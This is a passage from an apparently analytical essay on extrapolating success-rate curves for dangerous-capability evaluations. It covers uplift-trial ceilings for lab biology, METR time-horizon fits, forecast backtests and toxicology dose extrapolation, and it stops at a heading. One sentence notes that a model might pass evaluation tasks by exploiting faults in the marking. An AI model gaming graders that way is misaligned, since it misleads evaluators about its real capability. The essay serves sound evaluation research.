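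Other ceilings come from the people using the AI. Zhang and colleagues found that AI alone scored 49% on one molecular biology test, while novices with AI scored 25%. The co-author writing for METR similarly notes that the laboratory trial measured a model's ability combined with the participants' skill at using it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting.

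Physical work can also limit the success rate. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. If one physical step succeeds 30% of the time and AI can't improve it, the whole task can't succeed more than 30% of the time, however good the advice on the other steps.

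How much a ceiling matters depends on how far the curve is extrapolated. Suppose anchor studies find rates of 2% at a score of 0.30 and 5% at 0.50. The next table shows logistic curves with no baseline that pass through both points but level off at different ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Rate at 0.40 | Rate at 0.80 | Rate at 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.17% | 17.9% | 36.0% |
| 50% | 3.19% | 16.3% | 28.2% |
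| 30% | 3.20% | 14.5% | 21.7% |
| 15% | 3.26% | 11.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 3.33% | 8.9% | 9.7% |

With a decision threshold of 15%, a model that scores 0.80 fails if the ceiling is 50% and passes if it is 30%. With a ceiling of 15% or lower, every model passes, so assuming such a ceiling is the same as assuming the inability claim.

The two studies can't locate the ceiling, and a third at a score between theirs would barely help. At a score of 0.40, a study would need about 95,000 attempts to tell a 100% ceiling from a 10% one, and nearly three million to tell a 100% ceiling from a 30% one.

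The algebra shows why. Call the ceiling C and let x = C·e^z, where z = a + b·s as before. The curve is then

p = x/(1 + x/C)

When the rate is far below the ceiling, x/C is small and p is almost equal to x. In that range the curve is an exponential, and multiplying it by C has the same effect as adding log C to the intercept. A lower ceiling with a higher intercept therefore gives nearly the same rates. Data can distinguish the effects of the ceiling and the intercept only once the rate is a substantial fraction of the ceiling and the curve starts to flatten.

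Leaving the ceiling out gives a higher prediction at both 0.80 and 1.00. It can also do so when the anchor studies cover strong models and the new model is weak. If the studies found 50% at a score of 0.60 and 58% at 0.80, a logistic curve without a ceiling predicts 36% for a model that scores 0.25. A curve with a ceiling of 60% predicts 11%, because it levels off around the two high rates and drops steeply below them. A cautious modeller would therefore include a baseline, which raised the prediction in the earlier example, but leave out the ceiling unless there is separate evidence for it.

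Evidence for a lasting ceiling in biology is disputed. One commonly proposed cause is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by doing laboratory work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak) argues that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

A reanalysis of the trial also weakens the case for a fixed ceiling. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's work on molecular cloning. The original coding suggested that 56 people had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that only 29 people had reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, so the success rate at that stage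 could have been as high as 41%.

Wrong advice from the AI models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. If everyone in the AI group had started with a workable plan, the success rate for cloning might have been as high as 41% instead of 16%. That is probably an overestimate, since the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. Still, a modeller who had treated 16% as close to a physical limit would have set the ceiling too low.

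### Measuring partial progress

Researchers can give people partial credit too, as some benchmarks do for models that rarely finish. The trial's researchers divided every task except the pipetting warm-up into steps and fitted what statisticians call an ordinal model to the furthest step each participant reached. For each step k, the model has the form

log-odds of getting beyond step k = cₖ + β·(1 with AI, 0 without)

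The values cₖ let some steps be harder than others, while a single β measures the effect of AI within each task. Someone who stopped halfway now adds information about β instead of counting only as a failure. The probability that AI helped people get further was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because anyone who reached a late step also counts at all the earlier ones.

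Progress measures have given a clearer signal than completion rates, but they are proxies for completion. The AI group was behind at only one step, the last step of molecular cloning, which decided whether the task succeeded. An attacker who gets further and still fails causes less harm than one who finishes, so a steep curve for steps completed doesn't imply a steep curve for success. The model's single β also assumes that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount at every step. If AI helps mostly with planning and hardly with the final practical work, β will overstate its effect on completion.

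The coding of the steps can also mislead. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 workable plans where the original coding had 56, and this difference changes which step looks like the bottleneck. In virus production, 14 people in the AI group succeeded at the full task, but only 10 reached the trial's "milestone", which was supposed to mark partial success. The two criteria measured different things, and the researchers had lowered the threshold for full success to a fifth of its planned level after the study ended, though before they knew which group each result came from.

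Time to success is another graded outcome. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, with people who never succeeded counted as taking the whole study period. This measure is useful only when many people finish. For the three core tasks together, both groups averaged about 52 of a possible 53 days, because more than 90% of participants never finished.

A developer who uses steps completed or time taken as the outcome therefore needs a second curve that maps partial progress to full success. That curve may be easier to estimate than one from a benchmark score, since both measurements come from the same people doing the same work. But estimating it still requires enough people to finish, and only nine did in this trial.

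## What success rates by task length show about curve shape

The best-documented comparison of curves in AI evaluation uses software tasks rather than studies of harm. The evaluation organisation METR measures how often AI models complete tasks of different lengths, and several people have fitted different curves to its results. The data cover about 230 tasks with several attempts at each, so they are a far better test of a curve's shape than two or three anchor studies, though mostly in the middle of the curve.

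### The time-horizon curve

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). For most tasks it pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. AI models then attempt the same tasks alone, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of t:

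log(p/(1 − p)) = β·(log h − log t)

The curve crosses 50% at t = h, the 50% time horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve crosses 80% at the 80% horizon, which is h·(1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. A horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI model works on it.

The 80% horizon is read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. METR pointed out in January 2026 that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve independently, so an AI model that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

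A horizon curve shows how one AI model's success rate varies with task length, while an outcome curve shows how the success rate on one harmful task varies with the proxy scores of different AI models. If every AI model has the same β, the formula above gives both curves. The log-odds of success on a task of fixed length then rise linearly with log h, so the outcome curve is logistic when log h is the proxy score. If β differs between AI models, two models with the same horizon can have different success rates on the same task.

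The data can't be used to estimate the level of any harmful outcome rate, because the tasks are harmless and no human attacker takes part. The tasks also have a measure of difficulty, the time they take a human, which a set of attacks or laboratory procedures may not have. An inability argument usually concerns low success rates, which here means tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, but most of the debate about horizons has been about tasks short enough that an AI model almost always succeeds.

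### How far other curves move the horizons

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depended on the logistic curve. Its suite then had about 230 tasks, the shortest one second long and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. The study focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, about 12 hours. Few tasks were hard enough to show where the model's success rate dropped off, so its curve depended more on assumptions than weaker models' curves did.

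Some of the alternatives kept the logistic shape. One of these gave all AI models the same slope. Another multiplied every predicted rate by 0.995, on the reasoning that even people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 or 200 attempts. A third also multiplied by 0.995, and accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together. METR also fitted Cauchy and Weibull curves, tried minimising squared errors instead of maximising the likelihood, and used several methods that assume no formula for the curve, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

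Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factof about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternative methods shortened the 50% horizon, and many lengthened the 80% horizon. Other AI models' horizons generally varied less.

METR then tested how well each method predicted results left out of the fit. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. For each AI model and family, METR refitted the curve without that family's results and used it to predict them. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, which suggests that the separate slopes mostly captured noise. The Weibull curve, a local regression and most of the other logistic fits did nearly as well, so the test gave little reason to choose between a logistic and a Weibull shape.

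Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached the same result about slopes using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The shared slope predicted more accurately than METR's standard fit on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that AI models lose reliability at similar rates as software tasks get harder, which mildly supports using one outcome curve for several models.

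Nguyen and Fithian then improved on the shared-slope fit by replacing log t on the horizontal axis with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is the same for every AI model. It is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A 30-minute task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one, and going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. METR had tried flexible curves without success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI model.

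The new scale mainly helped with AI models whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, and that checks on a statistical model that assumes a straight line would not detect either change.

### Why failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

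Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy for it. To see how much this mattered, METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This only changed failures to successes, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to just over 2 hours.

These horizons imply a β of about 0.59 for the real data and 0.95 for the altered data. Opus 4.6 should therefore fail a one-minute task about once in 50 attempts on the real-data curve, and about once in 400 on the steeper altered-data curve.

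METR fits its curves by maximum likelihood, which penalises a curve for each failure by minus the logarithm of the failure probability that the curve predicted. For a failure on a one-minute task, the penalty is 6.0 for the steeper curve and 3.9 for the shallower one. It would be 9.2 for an even steeper curve that predicted one failure in 10,000. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore make the fitted β much lower.

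Lowering β pivots the curve rather than lowering all of it, because the curve still has to match the success rates on tasks that take several hours. The two curves for Opus 4.6 cross at about five and a half hours, where both give a success rate of 61%. For shorter tasks the shallower curve is lower, which shortens the 80% horizon. For longer tasks it is higher, so it falls to 50% only at 12 hours. Results on tasks so long that Opus 4.6 nearly always failed would have lowered the curve there, but the suite had no tasks over 30 hours. METR found that altering the short tasks substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the AI model closest to the suite's upper limit on task length.

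A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026 the fit included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%.

The effect on an extrapolated low rate is larger. For a 100-hour task, the shallower curve gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 22% and the steeper one gives 9%. If the decision threshold for such a task were 15%, failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes would determine whether the estimate exceeds it. In this case, they would push the decision towards caution, because they make the curve shallower and so raise the estimated rate.

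In a curve fitted to anchor studies, successes that would have happened without the AI flatten the slope in the same way, but this error favours the developer, as in the earlier example of an omitted baseline. A floor stops these successes from controlling the slope, and a ceiling just below 1 does the same for failures on easy tasks.

### Constant hazards and the Weibull curve

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an AI model has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human time, if it has got that far. This constant "hazard rate" makes success decay like a radioactive substance:

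p = 2^(−t/h)

On this curve, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The curve can arise when a task consists of many subtasks that must all succeed, as in the multi-step attacks discussed earlier. It has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon must be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise, and judged that his curve fitted about as well overall as METR's.

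A reanalysis by Gus Hamilton in January 2026 changed his mind. Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve, which adds a second parameter, k:

p = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

Here λ sets the time scale. If k is 1, this is Ord's curve. The hazard rises as the task goes on if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most values near 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people.

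Hamilton compared the Weibull with METR's log-logistic curve on 14 AI models. Each curve fitted better for seven of them, and a pooled analysis slightly favoured the log-logistic. The two curves gave almost the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but very different horizons at very high reliability. Ord puts the Weibull's 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic's, and Hamilton found a gap of about a hundredfold at 99.9%.

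These factors are sensitive to the fitted slopes. Suppose the Weibull has a k of 0.6, the logistic has a β of 1, and both have the same 50% horizon. The Weibull's 99% horizon is then 12 times shorter than the logistic's, and its 99.9% horizon is 54 times shorter. If β is instead 0.73, which makes the 80% horizons equal as well, the factors are only 2.2 and 4.4. A modest difference in steepness, rather than the shape of the tail, can therefore account for much of the disagreement about 99% reliability.

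The curve's shape matters a great deal at low success rates, even when the curves agree at both 50% and 80%. The next table uses an invented AI model with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of nine minutes. The last three curves match both horizons, but the constant-hazard curve can match only one, here the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 36-second task | 10-hour task | 100-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
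| Constant hazard | 99.3% | 0.1% | practically 0 |
| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 95.7% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| Log-logistic | 96.7% | 15.6% | 3.3% |
| Cauchy, in log time | 90.8% | 17.1% | 9.2% |

The Weibull falls so fast because it is the log-log curve described earlier when plotted against log time. That curve suits an attempt that many independent obstacles could stop. If the decision threshold is a 10% success rate on the ten-hour task, this AI model's predicted rate is below the threshold under the Weibull but not under the log-logistic. A developer who chose the Weibull because it fitted METR's data about as well as the log-logistic would be choosing the more lenient curve at low rates.

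Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take a suite of more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent of one another. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

### Why a good fit doesn't reveal the mechanism

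If AI models became less likely to fail as they got further into a task, that would be a reason to prefer a Weibull curve with k below 1, regardless of how well it fits the data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates by task length can't establish that models do become less likely to fail.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which can make the hazard appear to fall with task length even when it is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 failures per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour. The average success rate is then 52% on one-hour tasks and 42% on two-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 52% at one hour would give only 27% at two. The average falls more slowly because most of the successes on longer tasks come from easy ones.

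Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less can arise in this way, from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve is also compatible with hazards that rise within each task. A Weibull fit with k below 1 has the same ambiguity, so neither curve rules out that AI models become more likely to fail as a task goes on.

Tasks of equal length differ a lot in practice. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all the data, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by the same AI model at the same task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent and succeeded at the fitted rates.

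Repeated attempts can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ. Interpreting the result as a hazard still requires assuming that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task made up of only that start. Zhao ran four experiments with two open AI models and found that accuracy on the shared first steps fell in all four when the models were asked for twice as many steps. Longer inputs explained much of the drop. The experiments used artificial tasks, not METR's, but the results are a reason to doubt any extrapolation that treats a long attack as several short ones in a row.

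### When the choice of tasks matters more than the curve

METR concludes that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Resampling the tasks gives confidence intervals that often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which is more than the 1.5-fold spread between curves for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of that drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did unusually well.

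Task lengths are also uncertain. METR calculates that a researcher's estimate of a task's length, made without timing people, falls within a factor of four of the true length only 80% of the time. It tried to correct for such errors by adding more noise to the lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. Before the correction, the ordinary logistic, shared-slope and Weibull curves put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12, 8.4 and 11 hours. Afterwards, they put it at 7.6, 7.9 and 6.8 hours. Errors in task length may therefore explain some of the disagreement between curves, although METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

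Errors that shift all the times in the same direction would not make the curves disagree. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

METR's ranking of these uncertainties holds for 50% horizons within the range of the tasks. At 80%, the twofold spread between curves is already about as large as the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and at 99%, two well-fitting curves differ twentyfold, which is far larger than that uncertainty. The ranking also fails for long horizons. In May 2026, METR warned that its existing suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It has since extended the range, and Newsroom America's *METR's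 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update includes much longer tasks.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In January 2026 it estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks broken or wrongly marked. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, no AI model could succeed on more than 98% of them, and every 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

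A decision threshold of 1% has the same problem in reverse. On 300 tasks, a 1% success rate means three successes. If an AI model can pass 2% of the tasks by exploiting faults in the marking, its measured rate may never fall below the threshold, however hard the tasks are to do properly. METR checks for such passes by hand. An evaluator who relies on rates near 1% would have to do the same, and would need many tasks that the AI model almost always fails.

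## How well fitted curves predicted later models

METR tested a curve by holding back some of its tasks, but it still had each AI model's results on the other tasks. An inability argument about a future system needs a harder test, which is to fit a curve to older models and check it against newer ones. Several such forecasts are now old enough to check, and most were too low.

### A sigmoid that levelled off too soon

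Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the 50% time horizons of 15 leading AI models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid in the release date, d:

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling that the horizon approaches. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, so their typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes. The sigmoid's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was June 6, 2025. Ge and colleagues offered the curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a forecast.

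The curve still implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR put the horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at 92 minutes and that of Grok 4, released that July, at 110 minutes. A curve that passes close to both is at about 103 minutes at the inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is about twice that, or 3.4 hours.

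The sigmoid's advantage depends on measuring errors in minutes. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for weak and strong AI models. When errors are measured in minutes, the few strongest AI models dominate the total error because their horizons are much longer. GPT-5's horizon is 137 minutes, and GPT-4's is about 4. An 18-minute error on GPT-5 adds 324 to the sum of squared errors, but predicting 0.4 minutes for GPT-4 adds only 13. In logarithms, the tenfold error on GPT-4 adds about 270 times as much as the 13% error on GPT-5.

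The sigmoid appears to make an error of this kind. If it has a ceiling of 3.4 hours and passes near Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025, it puts GPT-4's at well under a minute. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing squared errors in minutes is unfair to METR's curve, which was fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons.

Refitting the sigmoid to the logarithms would probably just move its ceiling far above the observed data. It wouldn't do worse than the exponential, since a sigmoid with a very high ceiling is almost an exponential over the observed range. METR's 2025 paper had reported a sigmoid fit with its inflection far in the future. When all the data lie on the left side of a logistic, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings, and METR gives this instability as a reason for not using the curve.

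Neither scale is clearly right for judging progress. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark results may only rank AI models, without showing how much better one is than another. Later models are a better test, because a horizon far above 3.4 hours contradicts the ceiling on either scale.

### What METR measured next

That test was available before the paper came out, because METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, discusses this figure. METR measured it with the original task suite, so a change of tasks can't explain the difference. The software error described earlier can't explain it either, since even the largest correction reported in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) would leave Opus 4.5 at 3.9 hours.

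Later measurements were higher, which makes it less likely that the one noisy measurement was a fluke. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is above the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public AI models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

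The 27-hour horizon comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers, so it is not strictly comparable with the horizons that Ge and colleagues used. But it is about eight times the sigmoid's ceiling. Leaving out METR's public tasks changed Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of less than two, and a change of tasks would need a much larger effect than that to reconcile the new horizon with the predicted plateau.

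The exponential's predictions were also too low, though by less. Cotra, who works at METR, calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The error is larger over a longer span. If the horizon starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it reaches only about seven hours by November 2026.

Adjusting a forecast to the latest result didn't reliably improve it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by then, on tasks like those in METR's suite. The November figure is much closer to her January forecast. This comparison is rough too, because the tasks changed. Cotra had also doubted that METR could build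 tasks hard enough to measure the true horizon.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that equals only about four months of progress at the November growth rate. The growth rate itself could be biased if METR recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the rest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

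### A plateau made of several sigmoids

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which the horizon is the product of an AI model's base capability and a boost from training it to reason step by step. Each factor follows its own sigmoid. The base curve's inflection point is in November 2024, and the reasoning curve's is in June 2026. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

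This model had a squared error of 204, and a version with flexible splines in place of sigmoids had 512. The simple sigmoid had an error of only 27, despite having fewer parameters, because Ge and colleagues fitted it directly to the horizons, measured in minutes. They fitted the other two models to the successes and failures on individual tasks. A ranking by squared error therefore partly reflects which curves they fitted to minimise it.

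They prove that a product of staggered sigmoids can look exponential for a long time. If there are k of them, with inflections α apart, then between the first and last inflections the product is roughly

exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²)

where x is time. Differentiating the exponent gives the growth rate, k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero as one component after another levels off. Horizons should therefore take longer and longer to double. METR's estimate of the doubling time has instead shortened, from seven months to 3.6.

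Another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning would add another sigmoid and keep growth going, and Ge and colleagues leave open whether to expect one. This makes the model hard to refute, but it also means nobody can use it to predict when growth will plateau without first predicting the breakthroughs.

### Four shapes with the same past

Fifteen horizons provide little evidence for choosing a curve, since each one reduces hundreds of attempts to a single number. A Bayesian reanalysis in February 2026 instead used METR's task-level results, including those for GPT-5.2, to estimate task difficulty and AI models' ability together. It tried four shapes for ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic and a power law, which both allow faster than exponential growth; and a curve that levels off.

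All four curve shapes fitted almost equally well. Each had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual result, of about 0.067. Their scores for predicting left-out observations differed by at most about six points, too little to single out one shape. But their forecasts were very different. The shape that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the other three eventually reach any horizon. For an 80% horizon of 125 years, an equal mix of the two faster shapes gave an average forecast of April 2031, and the straight line's forecast was about 1.7 years later.

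A METR researcher replied that the reanalysis had left out older AI models, going back to 2019, which some of the shapes would probably fit badly, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would do best on the full record. When the reanalysis added the older models, the scores differed even less, by about three points. The extra years did little to distinguish the four smooth shapes because none of them could follow a bend in the trend around 2024.

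The reanalysis got 80% horizons much shorter than METR's, but a statistician working with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that the reanalysis had treated guessed task lengths like timed ones, which makes tasks of the same nominal length look more varied than they are. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timings from people who had completed them. The 80% horizon was therefore in dispute even before anyone extrapolated it.

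The test on left-out observations could not have shown which forecast was right. It predicts each observation from all the others, which usually include AI models released both earlier and later. This is interpolation, where the four curve shapes give similar predictions. To test a forecast, the modeller has to leave out every AI model released after some date.

The same limit applies to the flexible curve of Nguyen and Fithian. Their method estimates a separate ability for each AI model, so it needs some of a model's results before it can predict the rest. Their curve is also a natural spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that becomes a straight line beyond the data. Past the longest task, the method loses its flexibility and gives an ordinary logistic curve in log time, with a slope that depends on the tasks near that length.

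### Backtests of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been tested more strictly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways to predict the best score that any AI model has reached by a given time. Two use a sigmoid to predict the score directly from either the release date or the amount of computation used in training. The other four use a straight line to predict general capability, then a sigmoid to convert that to a score. They measure general capability by either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, or PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation in scores across benchmarks.

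Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 AI models into four groups by release date. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for leading AI models across six benchmarks.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training computation | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

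An error of 8 percentage points is tolerable for a benchmark score of 50%, but it is larger than an entire decision threshold of 5%. The forecasts were also short, with some test periods lasting only two months. All six methods end in a sigmoid, so the backtest compares different inputs to the curve and provides no evidence that a sigmoid predicts better than other shapes.

Sloth, a 2024 method by Maia Polo and colleagues, learns the link function from the data instead of assuming a fixed shape. But Pimpale and colleagues point out that Sloth can't make predictions for a new family of AI models until someone has tested members of that family on several benchmarks. It is therefore of little use for forecasting AI models that don't exist yet.

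Pimpale and colleagues then used release date to predict Elo, and Elo to forecast scores for January 2026. On Cybench, they forecast 55% for AI models running in simple testing software and 66% for the best publicly known setups. Both forecasts were too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 55% by October 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released before the end of that year, would have scored 78% on the full set even if it had failed all five tasks that Anthropic's subset leaves out.

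They expected the best Cybench score to reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval that began in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was out by February and solved the whole subset, which corresponds to 87.5% to 100% of the full set, so it reached or nearly reached 90% before the interval began. Like the confidence intervals discussed earlier, this one was calculated as if the fitted curves were correct. It also doesn't allow for a change in the trend.

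The forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, seems to have been more accurate. It was 54% with simple software and 87% with the best setups. A commenter on tdo's post put the best score at about 64% in April 2025 and about 75% in August. At that pace, it would have reached nearly 89% by January 2026, although scores usually rise more slowly as they near a ceiling.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative, because nearly all the AI models in their data were developed before companies began training models to reason at length. The miss on Cybench is consistent with that warning, but doesn't show which step of the forecast failed. AI models may have gained general capability faster than the straight line predicted, or they may have become better at hacking than the sigmoid predicted from their Elo. The second possibility is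 more worrying for an inability argument, because that argument uses a curve from general scores to a particular harmful ability.

### From benchmark scores to real work

All these tests involve predicting a benchmark result from time or general capability. They apply only by analogy to a curve that maps a proxy score to an outcome rate, because people's success at a harmful task may not follow the same pattern. They do suggest that a close fit to past data is poor evidence of the curve's shape beyond that data, but they don't show in which direction a particular outcome curve will be wrong.

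The closest thing to a test on real work suggests errors in the opposite direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted AI models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index into METR-style 80% horizons and compared them with the horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own staff's use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap represents about 18 months of progress. Naam made the comparison after the companies published their data. Company work also differs from benchmark tasks in many ways, so the gap is not due only to error in a curve.

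Uneven recent progress may be part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations in its November study, and that METR staff judged none of the designs useful. A curve that has tracked progress on coding tasks could therefore overestimate progress on harmful tasks that depend on judgement or laboratory skill.

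If benchmark scores rise faster than forecast, a developer who set a score limit years in advance has less time than planned before an AI model reaches it. If the curve that maps scores to real success is too steep, the limit is lower than it needs to be. These two errors may partly offset each other, but nobody has shown this for any harmful task.

None of these tests used benchmark scores to predict an anchor study's result before the study took place. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, forecasters did predict the Active Site trial's result in advance, but they gave their own judgements rather than the output of a fitted curve, so their overestimate isn't evidence against any particular link function.

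A future trial could provide such a test if someone published the predictions of several curves before it began. In the earlier example with two anchor studies, about 40 attempts with the new model would have been enough to tell the linear curve from the logistic. The Active Site trial had 77 people in its AI group, but if the predicted rates were as low as those it found, the curves would be much closer together and a trial of that size probably couldn't separate them.

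## How toxicology extrapolates beyond its data

Toxicologists have been extrapolating fitted curves since at least 1961, nearly always downwards. They give animals high doses of a chemical and infer the cancer risk to people who take in far less of it. They use high doses because large tests are too expensive. *Saccharin Risks*, part of a 1977 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, explains that a cancer test can practically use only about 100 animals, so researchers choose doses meant to give cancer to at least 10% of them. For saccharin, the dose was equivalent to 800 diet drinks a day. Regulators worry about much smaller risks, such as one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. Showing directly that a risk is that low would require testing about three million animals and finding no tumours in any of them.

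American law at first avoided extrapolation through the Delaney Clause of 1958, under which no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. Mantel and Bryan (1961) suggested calculating a "virtually safe" dose instead, with a risk of 1 in 100 million. They extrapolated down a probit curve in the logarithm of the dose, with a slope of one standard deviation for each tenfold change in dose. This slope was cautious because it is shallower than animal data usually show, but a straight line to zero risk at zero dose is more cautious still. To reduce a 10% risk to 1 in 100 million, the dose must fall about 21,000-fold under their curve and ten-million-fold under the straight line.

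### Curves that agree at 10% and disagree at one in a million

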